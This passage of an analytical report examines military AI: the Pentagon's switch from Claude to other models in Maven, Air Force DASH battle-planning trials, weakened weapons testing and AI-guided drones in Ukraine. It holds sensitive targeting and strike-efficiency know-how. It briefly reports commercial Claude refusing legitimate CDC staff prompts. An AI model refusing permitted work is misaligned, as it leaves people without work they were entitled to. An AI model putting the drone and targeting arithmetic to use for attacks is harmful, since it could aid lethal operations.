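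The way the Pentagon used Claude also made it easier to remove. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran on top of existing software in a few controlled places, with no connection to weapons. A chatbot that summarises reports is easier to replace than an agent that has managed a headquarters' files, forms and schedules for a year. If the armed forces move to agents, as Hegseth wants, the next switch could be much harder.

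### What users noticed

Michael said in September that the change had "been great". He said people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Michael wrote the memo that justified the ban, so he is not a neutral judge, and he offered no measurements.

The comparison was probably also unfair to Claude. The Pentagon had little reason to approve new versions of a model that it was removing, so users were likely comparing a recent ChatGPT with an older Claude. The comparison would then be evidence that newer models are better than older ones. Speed is an advantage when a missile launcher is about to move, but Michael didn't say whether Grok's faster answers were as accurate.

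Kahn worried that switching models would lead to errors that users may not notice. People who work with a model for months learn where it goes wrong. Suppose an analyst has found that the old model confuses towns with similar names but is reliable about dates, so she checks only the towns. If the new model is reliable about towns but gets dates wrong, she will keep checking the towns and pass on the wrong dates. Kahn expected the risk to be highest early on and the most skilled users to have the most to relearn. Sankar's assurance that there was no operational impact doesn't rule out such errors, because a reader can't tell from a summary alone that a date is wrong.

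One official, who spoke anonymously to Vincent, pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. That difference is much larger than any between ChatGPT and Claude. The official attributed it to the limited connections between GenAI.mil's models and other tools. The portal didn't let other software call the models, offered no access to the official's inbox and had no way to build agents.

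A single anecdote, probably about a task that suits AI, can't establish a general twelvefold difference. The restrictions may also vary between users, since a GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. But the explanation is plausible, because GenAI.mil already had Gemini and had just added ChatGPT and Grok, and it is hard to believe Claude is twelve times as productive as all three. An assistant that can open the relevant emails and update the spreadsheet saves more time than an equally capable one that needs everything pasted in.

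### Military versions of commercial models

The Pentagon intended GenAI.mil for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It planned to offer Claude there alongside Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, but the dispute ended the plan to include Claude. The versions of ChatGPT and Grok on the portal are approved up to Impact Level 5, as Claude was in 2025.

The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs". The features it lists are chat, file uploads, projects and custom assistants for repeated tasks, with more to follow. The commercial product already has these features, and the announcement that Vincent reported also promised "a familiar commercial experience". Tailoring a model can mean training it further on examples from a particular field, such as intelligence reports or maintenance records, or changing its instructions and its rules about what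 to refuse. The published description gives little sign that ChatGPT Mil was trained further in this way.

Anthropic made a version of Claude, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. Its military usage policy allowed work that the commercial policy restricted, including the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block an answer, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The practical value of such changes became clear in 2025, when commercial Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. A military planner using commercial Claude would run into refusals more often, because much of the job is asking how to destroy things.

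Removing a model's refusals gives users access to more of its existing knowledge but adds no knowledge of war. Several start-ups are trying to fill that gap. Smack Technologies is building chatbot-like products that learn from military intelligence and operators' experience, and a separate set of products for remote battlefields. Jason Rathje of webAI, a former Air Force acquisitions officer, told Defense One that military customers want control over the model, the data and the computers it runs on. Sherman Williams, whose fund invests in such companies, accepts that none of them will beat the big laboratories on tests of reasoning, but argues that a model 85 percent as capable is worth more if it still works when the network fails.

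Much of this work consists of adapting open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Sankar said in October that the Pentagon now also uses open-weight models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, alongside those of xAI, OpenAI and Google. A military that holds the weights doesn't need a supplier's permission to keep using them. Using an open model would have prevented the dispute with Anthropic, but it means accepting a weaker model if the best ones stay closed.

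### Interchangeable models or interchangeable suppliers

The switch may mean that models are interchangeable and the capability lies in the platform. People kept using Maven after it lost the model it had used since late 2024, and the number of users doubled over a period that included the change. Sankar also told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. With eight-hour days and five-day weeks, that is 4,000 hours of work reduced to four. If this is true, and if replacing Claude had no operational impact, then the thousandfold reduction in labor did not depend on any one company's model.

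Both claims come from an executive whose company sells the platform, and Palantir gains if customers think of models as parts to plug into it. Even if both are true, the Pentagon still depends on Palantir. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that a state should treat commercial models as replaceable and own the layer that routes requests, keeps records and controls approvals. Its test for any system is whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy or withdrew. In Maven, Palantir supplies most of that layer. The Pentagon can therefore pass the test for Anthropic and still fail it for Palantir, and the first reading implies that losing Palantir would do far more damage than losing Anthropic.

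The other reading is that the switch was quick only because several companies had comparable frontier models, so it doesn't show that the military could do without one. Officials behaved as if the quality of the model mattered. In February Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use emergency powers to compel the company to supply it. That may have been a bargaining tactic, but Michael made a similar point in September, when the bargaining was over. He said relying on one model was a mistake, partly because it might have fallen behind the frontier and left troops with something worse.

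The switch is evidence against the idea that Claude had a special ability that Maven needed. It doesn't show which of the two readings is right, because both predict that switching from one good model to another would be easy. The table uses invented figures for the time an analyst needs to prepare one target file.

| Model in the system | Minutes if the platform does most of the work | Minutes if the frontier model does most of the work |
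|---|---|---|
| No language model | 25 | 100 |
| An older, weaker model | 22 | 60 |
| Claude | 20 | 20 |
| Another frontier model | 20 | 20 |

The Pentagon's switch in 2026 allows a comparison of only the last two rows, which are the same in both columns, while the first two rows differ. The only public estimate for the first row comes from an unnamed official, who told Manson of a fivefold gain from language models. That gain would match the right-hand column, but the evidence is too weak to support much of a conclusion.

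Better evidence would be fairly easy to get. The Pentagon could give similar staffs the same exercise with no language model, a weak one and a current one, and record how long they take and how many mistakes they make. It may already have some of this evidence, since its approval tests compare models with one another and with people. Nemotron's use could provide another check, because users who build applications on Palantir's platform can choose their own model. If they choose an open model for demanding work and do as well with it, that would support the first reading. If they use it only for simple summaries and return to the leading closed models for planning, that would support the second.

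Knowing why the last tenth of the systems took so long to switch would also help. The reason may have been paperwork, or that nobody had got round to them. But if they were the systems people had built most around Claude's particular strengths, the average speed of the switch understates how hard it was to replace Claude in those cases.

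## The US Air Force's tests of AI battle planning

Since 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. They compare how military staff handle similar problems with and without AI. The main results favour AI by a wide margin, but they come from short, unclassified trials. The Pentagon is still debating how much more testing such tools need before they are used in combat.

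### Five experiments in Las Vegas

Air battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. In the DASH experiments, they worked through simulated crises under time pressure at an unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas. Software developers watched them work without AI, then wrote tools and adjusted them as the battle managers tried them out. Each experiment lasted about two weeks.

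The first three tests each covered one small part of the job. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Officials call this list of decisions the Transformational Model, but it is not an AI model.

| Experiment | Software teams | Task | Main published result |
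|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | 5 | Decide what to do about something on the battlefield, such as attack, rescue or resupply it | Decisions seven times faster, with three times as many valid answers |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | 7 | Choose the best weapon for a target | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | 7 | Build a full course of action, with refuelling, jamming and other support | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% for people |
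| MASH, May 2026 | 7 | All three tasks in sequence | One team finished five or six jobs in the time it had needed for one |
| DASH, July 2026 | Not given | Ambiguous problems with changing rules of engagement | No viability figures |

In each of the first four experiments, one team was made up of the Air Force's own coders and the rest came from industry. Canadians took part in DASH-1 and DASH-3, and Britons took part in DASH-3.

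The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, with researchers from its 711th Human Performance Wing collecting data on the operators. In DASH-3 it counted a plan as a success if it was "viable and tactically valid". Henley's announcement of that result, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives neither the scoring rules nor the number of plans behind the percentages. It is also unclear whether the graders knew which plans came from a machine. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026) reports that in MASH, the people using the tools also served as "expert evaluators" while helping the developers improve them. That is a good way to improve software, but an independent tester would want different people to do the two jobs.

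### What kind of AI it was

The tools were purpose-built software, and at least some of them included language models. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the experiments, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the Air Force told companies what a tool had to produce and left the design "totally up to industry". Most of the companies are anonymous. One that identified itself, Raft, brought to DASH-1 a decision engine and a platform that combines data, AI agents and language models of various sizes, according to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*.

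Two vendors in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That looks more like software working through combinations of aircraft and weapons than a chatbot writing plans. Ohlund said that a single fix to one vendor's algorithm would have raised its share of valid answers from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

DASH is therefore evidence that AI can help with battle planning, but weak evidence about what a frontier model contributes. Models have improved a lot since 2025. A current model might match the best DASH-3 tool after reading the same briefing papers, with no custom code, or it might still need an ordinary search program to keep track of fuel and flying times. An inexpensive trial with both kinds of tool could settle this.

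### From 400 times faster to six

The most quoted number comes from DASH-2. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that AI produced plans 400 times as fast as people. The AI produced ten plans in eight seconds, or one every 0.8 seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, or one every 320 seconds.

The wait for a set of options fell from 960 seconds to eight, a 120-fold reduction. The rest of the 400-fold gain comes from counting the additional options, but no commander needs 400 plans. Ohlund gave a much lower figure of 16-fold for the same experiment in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The figures may refer to different parts of the job.

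Some of the AI's plans also wouldn't have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said a tool might, for example, pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. An officer has to know the weapon well to notice a mistake like that.

Much of the speed advantage disappears once someone has to check the plans. Suppose an officer takes two minutes to check each plan and stops at the first one that works. If 70 percent of plans are valid, the officer has to check 1.4 plans on average (1 ÷ 0.7). The table also uses 70 percent for plans made by people, because the Air Force reported that people and the software had about the same error rate.

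| Source of the plans | Time to produce | Average time to check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 70% valid | 16 min | 2 min 51 s | 18 min 51 s |
| AI, 70% valid | 8 s | 2 min 51 s | 2 min 59 s |
| AI, 97% valid | 8 s | 2 min 4 s | 2 min 12 s |

The AI's advantage is now about sixfold, which is still large. Making the software instantaneous would save another eight seconds, while raising the share of valid plans from 70 to 97 percent would save about 45 seconds. The calculation assumes that the officer catches every bad plan. An officer who skips the check saves nearly three minutes but sends aircraft on an unworkable mission three times in ten.

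Producing more plans doesn't help much either. The 6,000 solutions in DASH-2 come to about 300 per problem. Checking that many at two minutes each would take ten hours. The tools ranked their suggestions so that nobody would have to read them all, but software that fails to account for clouds when it picks a weapon may make the same mistake when it ranks the results.

### What the 97 percent leaves out

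DASH-3 is more impressive because it measured whether the plans were viable. People typically took 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

The human figure, however, covers the whole group, while the AI figure is the best result among several tools. Picking the best result afterwards inflates the score. If seven tools each had a true success rate of 80 percent and produced 30 plans, the highest score would be around 90 percent by chance. The Air Force had also chosen the companies whose proposals seemed to show the best understanding of the problem. It hasn't published the other tools' scores, so there is no AI average to compare with the human one.

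Ohlund acknowledged other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and an hour to solve them. Everyone got about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and under stress people forgot or misremembered them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. An experienced staff doing its usual work would probably have scored better than 48 percent.

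The unfamiliarity was partly fair, though, because the Pentagon wants battle managers to draw on every service's weapons, and few of them know them all. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop at DASH-2 that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. A tool that stores the range of every Navy missile would help him most with those systems.

The winning company's software also had a good deal of help from its developers, who had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form it could use. In a real war, missile stocks and aircraft positions would keep changing, and somebody would have to keep preparing the new data in the same way. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for about 50 Air Force command and control programmes,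 described incompatible data formats as one of his toughest problems.

Practice may account for part of the gains. In DASH-1, battle managers went through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). People tend to do better the second time anyway. The MASH result has the same problem, because a captain compared his team's work with the tool to its work a week earlier. Half the teams could have used the AI first to cancel out the effect of practice.

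The more serious omission is an enemy who tries to defeat the planner. Exercise staff wrote the scenarios, and in DASH-3 they even had to add the weather by hand, announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. The Air Force has published no results showing how the tools perform when their data links are jammed, their data contains false reports or an opponent learns their patterns. If a planner always chooses the shortest route around known air defences, an enemy can work out where to put the next missile battery. Ohlund said of the AI's advantage over people that "the computer does not forget," but it would also keep treating a decoy as real unless someone told it that the decoy was fake.

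The July 2026 experiment went some way towards this. According to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, it had changing rules of engagement and focused on game theory, the study of choices that depend on what an opponent does. Any success rates the Air Force releases from it will be more informative than the 97 percent figure.

Generating a course of action is also only one of the 13 battle management decisions. If software got each one right 97 percent of the time, and errors were independent and uncorrected, about 67 percent of plans would contain no mistakes (0.97¹³). Staff would correct some errors, so the true figure should be higher. MASH, which linked three decisions, was a first test of this problem. Ohlund reported faster decisions, but said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the analysis was still under way.

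Ohlund said that none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use. Developers wrote them in only two weeks, but the Air Force had started work on its map of decisions in early 2022, and in the summer of 2026 officials still described the move to classified networks as a future step. After more than four years, the laboratory programme was promising, but the Air Force had not announced any use in an operation.

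### What a military test has to establish

The Pentagon has a formal process for answering the questions that DASH left open. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, distinguishes developmental testing, which establishes whether a system meets its technical specifications, from operational testing, which establishes whether it would be useful in combat. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing for major programmes. A realistic trial of an AI planner would have an ordinary staff use it for days on its own network while an opposing team jammed and deceived it.

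General-purpose models don't suit this process well. A missile is built for one task, so testers can list the conditions it will face and fire it in each, but a planning assistant will accept almost any request. Even a short list of 10 kinds of target, 10 weapons, five kinds of weather and four levels of jamming gives 2,000 combinations, and different wordings of the request add more. Testers can only try a sample of these, and a model that does well on the sample may not do well on the rest.

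Frequent model updates also make testing harder. If a trial takes three months and a better model arrives every two, troops will have replaced the tested model, or be about to, by the time the results are in. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that general-purpose models have made the traditional approach of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete.

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, would let testers evaluate each new model in hours or days, but few public ones exist for military work. Studies of benchmarks for language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*. Only about 2 percent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. A new model can therefore be released with excellent scores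 in coding and mathematics but no public score for planning an air campaign.

CSIS counted public papers, so it would have missed any secret benchmarks. It was also proposing to build its own. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* found a similar gap inside the Pentagon. The Pentagon had a pilot project with Scale AI but no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for open-ended uses.

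CSIS recommends "uplift studies", which compare performance on the same task with and without AI, in settings where information is missing and the enemy is deceptive. It also suggests judging a model like a junior staff officer, by whether it understands what the commander wants when the orders are vague. DASH is already a rough uplift study. With a fixed set of secret problems, it could become a benchmark for measuring whether the tools improve from year to year.

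### Fewer testers and more waivers

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 46, or by about half, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Steckler's figure of nearly 74 percent may include the contractors, whose support the order also ended. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

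A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that he had been partly right. The changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the effects extended to programmes on the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons. Losing oversight is a particular problem there because those programmes skip parts of the normal process.

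The Barrier Removal Board can waive rules that aren't in statute, so it could let a planning tool skip a certification that the Pentagon itself requires. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists test, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that Hegseth's strategy told the board to eliminate. The board couldn't cancel the independent operational testing that Congress requires for major programmes, but that testing may be less thorough with half the staff.

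Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, pointed out in WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy doesn't mention compensating controls (substitute safeguards) for these waivers. One such control would be to restrict an untested planner to exercises until someone has tried it under jamming. It is unclear how many testing rules the board has waived, so the board's effect on safety is hard to judge.

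Congress, by contrast, has pushed for AI evaluation. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 created a steering committee of senior officials whose duties include setting policy on evaluating AI. The act also required a new framework for testing models. In *Agentic Warfare*, even Scale AI, which sells agents to the military, asks for more independent testing, which helps suppliers with good products prove their quality.

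### Speed and trust

The Air Force's AI strategy calls for a move from "deliberate experimentation" to use across the service. There are sound reasons to hurry. In tests, one tool got 97 percent of plans right, while staff without it got 48 percent right. If that result holds up outside the laboratory, withholding the tool could lead to avoidable deaths. Developers also learn quickly from real users. One argument in War on the Rocks is that if lawyers and compliance officers decide what makes AI trustworthy, more money will go towards making sure someone can take the blame and less towards winning wars.

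Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers should have been removed, but they argue that rushing an evaluation defeats its purpose. If nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators discover the failures themselves, stop trusting it and work around it. Something similar happened in tests that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran several years ago, when a pilot switched off an AI assistant in a fighter cockpit because he thought it would endanger him. Kane and Chaudhry also note that the department missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so removing barriers hasn't been enough to keep them on schedule.

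The use of GenAI.mil is evidence against the prediction that people will refuse to use untested AI. In September 2025, The War Zone reported that less than 2 percent of the Pentagon's workforce used AI at work. By July 2026, more than half of the portal's intended users were using it, and hardly any of them can have waited for an operational test. Drafting an email is much less dangerous than planning an air strike, but the case of the officer who kept accepting Maven's detections also suggests that people are at least as likely to trust AI too much as to refuse to use it.

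Using a tool can build trust in it without making it accurate. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen arrived at DASH-3 as a sceptic and came to trust the software after seeing that some of its output was "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. Her trust is sensible if she can recognise the other 20 percent. Test results would help her know where to look, for example if they showed that a tool handles fuel well and weather badly. Training has to pass that knowledge on, and Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that getting airmen comfortable with AI agents will also take new doctrine and permissions.

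In a separate review, GAO recommended involving testers from the start of development, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' views throughout. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the review's 13 recommendations.

The DASH format suggests that a useful test could fit within Hegseth's 30 days. In two weeks, a standing team could give each new model problems its developers had never seen, jam the network, plant false reports and have officers grade the plans without knowing which were the AI's. This would give commanders an error rate for the model they are about to use, though it wouldn't replace a full operational trial. The Pentagon would need people to write new scenarios and grade the plans every time a model came out, which would be hard while cutting its testing staff.

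## AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian and Russian engineers test their drone software against an enemy who jams the drones and sets out decoys. The US Air Force's published battle-planning results include no such test. Most of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small and cheap aircraft that a pilot flies using live video from an onboard camera. Drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

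The AI on these drones is mostly image-recognition software running on a small computer. No general-purpose model flies them, so this case differs slightly from the others. It shows how fast an army under attack can turn narrower kinds of commercial AI into a weapon.

### What the software does and what the pilot does

Engineers have automated three parts of a strike. Automatic target recognition detects an object in the video, classifies it as, say, a tank or a person, and tracks it. Terminal guidance steers the drone to a target its pilot has chosen, even if the radio link fails. Navigation software locates the drone without GPS by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite images and terrain data.

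The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, splits the flying between the pilot and software. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* described the process in March 2025. The pilot enters a PIN to unlock the targeting function and flies the drone towards the front. If jamming breaks up the signal, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is past the jamming. The pilot then finds a target on the screen and locks on, and the software flies the final approach. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the drone's course towards thinner armour.

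A newer drone from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, flies itself for the last 500 metres, and dozens of military units use it, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). At 100 km/h, that distance takes 18 seconds. This is the hardest part of the flight, but a person still has to launch the drone, fly it to that point and choose the target.

| Task | What people still do | Use by late 2026 |
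|---|---|---|
| Navigation without GPS | Plan the route | Routine on some types of drone |
| Target recognition | Check the label and choose | Routine |
| Terminal guidance | Choose the target | Large scale, both sides |
| Choosing the final target | Choose the place and the type of object | Trials, some of them in combat |
| Coordinating a group | Set the mission and often finish it by hand | Small groups |

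Navigation without GPS works best for drones that fly high, because the ground then looks much as it does in a satellite image. An FPV drone flying just above the trees doesn't have that view. Long-range drones need the technology most, since they have to cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 km wide along the border. Even so, in early 2025 operators of the long-range Lyutyi drone flew its final approach mostly by hand. The Lyutyi reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of Ukraine's successful attacks on oil refineries.

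Terminal guidance reduces the skill needed for a drone strike more than it reduces the number of people involved. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, while learning to fly an FPV drone well by hand takes many hours of practice. But a typical strike still involves a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensors, an engineer preparing the explosive and a commander who approves the attack.

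### Drones needed for each arrival

The most quoted figures for the benefit of AI guidance come from the March 2025 CSIS study. It estimated that around 10 to 20 percent of drones reach their target without AI guidance, and 70 to 80 percent with it. The table shows what those rates mean for a unit planning an attack. The last column assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently.

| Share of drones that arrive | Average drones per arrival | Drones needed for a 90% chance of at least one arrival |
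|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 22 |
| 20% | 5 | 11 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2 |

CSIS reported that units could often use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine. Drones tend to fail together, because a jammer that stops one will probably stop the next, so a unit relying on radio control might lose all 22 drones.

The guidance is also cheap. Steckler gives a price of $300 per drone for The Fourth Law's modules. If a drone costs $500 (an invented but plausible price), the module raises the cost to $800. At the midpoints of CSIS's ranges, the cost per arrival falls from about $3,330 ($500 ÷ 0.15) to about $1,070 ($800 ÷ 0.75). But the best pilots get up to half their drones through by hand, at as little as $1,000 per arrival, so the module saves them nothing. Ukraine is short of both average and very good pilots, and the module is valuable to an army because it lets an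 average pilot do as well as a very good one.

These rates come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. Pilots may have saved the guided drones for clear weather or for targets that were easy to lock on to, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting high rates. The difference is so large that some of it is surely real, but the rate could differ from 75 percent under other conditions.

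A drone that reaches its target also does not necessarily destroy it. Ukrainian operators expected guided drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which for a tank means hitting it somewhere. A tank's weak points are small, and a hit elsewhere may only disable it. Suppose pilots destroy the target in half of their arrivals and the software does so in a quarter (both figures are invented). The average number of drones per destroyed target then falls from 13.3 with pilots to 5.3 with the software, so a fivefold gain in arrivals destroys only two and a half times as many tanks with the same number of drones.

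Forecasts have tended not to distinguish hits from killing power. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5 percent. Breaking Defense (2025) concluded that this would give "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". If half of a fleet becomes four times as likely to hit, the fleet's hits rise 2.5 times (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4). Reaching twelve times as many hits would also require almost five times as many drones, and killing power might not rise by the same amount. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that many FPV drones now carry some AI but that most are only as effective as their pilots.

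### Why a frontier model stays on the ground

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that the AI in his drones is "very different" from the kind in the data centres that power Claude. A frontier model needs racks of processors and a lot of electricity. An FPV drone has to carry its computer, battery and explosive, so any weight added for computing reduces its range or payload.

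Running the model in a data centre and sending it the drone's video would make the drone depend on a radio link again. The enemy jams that link, which is why the software was put on the drone.

Delay is just as much of a problem. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 28 metres a second, so software that processes 30 video frames a second can correct its course about once every metre. If a model took three seconds to respond, the drone would travel 83 metres in that time, and a truck moving at 60 km/h would travel 50 metres. Steckler reports that models capable of reasoning run far too slowly on a drone for combat, and that systems combining vision with language remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations.

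The best visual detection models that run on small chips perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, according to Steckler. If that loss is proportional, a model that scores 50 on a detection test in the laboratory would score about 35 on a drone. This limit is tightest on the cheap, expendable drones that matter most in Ukraine, since larger aircraft can carry better computers. It will loosen as chips improve.

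Commercial AI has still contributed a great deal. Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots, is used in drones on both sides. Ukrainian engineers start from open-source vision models and public training methods, and some use ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. Skydio, an American drone manufacturer, first wrote its tracking software to follow athletes. Azhnyuk previously sold pet cameras.

The Ukrainians had to do the rest themselves, which meant labelling images of Russian equipment, training models small enough for the chips, and connecting the models to the flight controls. One company's kit, about the size of a bar of soap, takes several weeks to a month to fit to each new type of drone. The defence ministry also began classifying guidance modules as separate products so that the armed forces could buy them without the drones.

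Language software is useful away from the drone. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, picks out names and places, and puts them on the army's digital map. Its founder told CSIS that it cuts human labour by about 99 percent. A frontier model could plausibly do that job, or help engineers write a drone's code, because the drone would not have to carry the hardware that runs the model.

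### Collecting and labelling the war

In 2022 nobody sold software that could pick out Russian vehicles in drone footage. Volunteers who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team first trained models on video they had labelled from fixed cameras beside main roads used by Russian columns. When the Russians retreated from northern Ukraine, columns stopped passing the cameras and the models lost much of their value. The team had to start again with drone video, in which vehicles are smaller and the angle keeps changing.

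CSIS describes the system the team had by March 2025. Volunteers and private companies label footage under common rules that cover resolution, season and other conditions. The team keeps a separate set of images for testing, with tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets, so that a model can't pass by memorising its training pictures. An approved manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its drone's camera and altitude, and train a model on it inside the ministry's protected system. The team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one.

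Much of the footage comes through Delta, the Ukrainian software that combines drone video, satellite images and other reports on one map. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers, so part of the data infrastructure existed six years before the full-scale invasion. Ukrainian forces now produce tens of terabytes of data a day in the course of fighting.

American forces have more money and more sensors but less usable data. Steckler cites the Army's unlabelled records and a Navy official who said the service was capturing only "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produce. Better storage and labelling would fix part of this, but American forces would still lack footage recorded through jamming by drones about to hit camouflaged vehicles, because they have not fought that kind of war.

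Autonomy can require a lot of data. The latest dataset from Waymo, the self-driving car company, covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and the company still employs people to help the cars out of difficult situations remotely. Ukrainian footage would be of limited help to an American developer, because training a model to find tanks in Ukrainian fields doesn't teach it to find ships in the Pacific. Unmanned ships still struggle to spot whales because so few training images exist, according to a manufacturer Steckler interviewed.

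### Drones that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had chosen its final target without a pilot. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes their evidence. The drone was one of a group of about six, which had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator and were not transmitting. Each carried a Jetson computer. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images it used to navigate and the code listing the objects it was meant to attack.

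An operator had apparently sent the drone to that petrol station, where its software was supposed to find a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a nearby building and never reached a tank. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones but not in the one that killed people, and the technical findings come from one side in the war. Still, the missing antennas are hard to explain if a pilot was flying.

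Steckler wrote the following month that all unmanned systems still need at least one human pilot, which the Molniya seems to contradict. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Whether a drone counts as fully autonomous depends on the definition. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Molniya appears to meet that test, but it would fail a stricter one that requires a drone to take a goal and work out the route, the target and the method of attack for itself.

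Ukraine is moving in the same direction. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the armed forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers of the Khartiia brigade have described using the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat that can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming. For now these drones are usable only in the narrow sense, since a petrol station is much easier to find than a hidden gun.

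### Groups, salvos and swarms

Fink and Westlake write in *NATO Drones* (2026) that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems and that NATO must quickly follow. The Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi argues in *Drone Swarms* (2026) that neither Russia nor Ukraine has a swarm at scale. They disagree partly because Militarnyi reserves the word "swarm" for autonomous drones that share information and reassign tasks as a group. Under that definition, a hundred drones flying fixed routes at the same time are a salvo, and Russia's large nightly raids are mostly salvos.

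A few systems in Ukraine pass the stricter test. With Swarmer's Styx, an operator sets the mission and the area, and the drones divide up scouting and attack and adjust when some are lost. But Militarnyi describes combat deployments of three, eight or at most 25 drones. Azhnyuk, whose company sells guidance for single drones, called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026.

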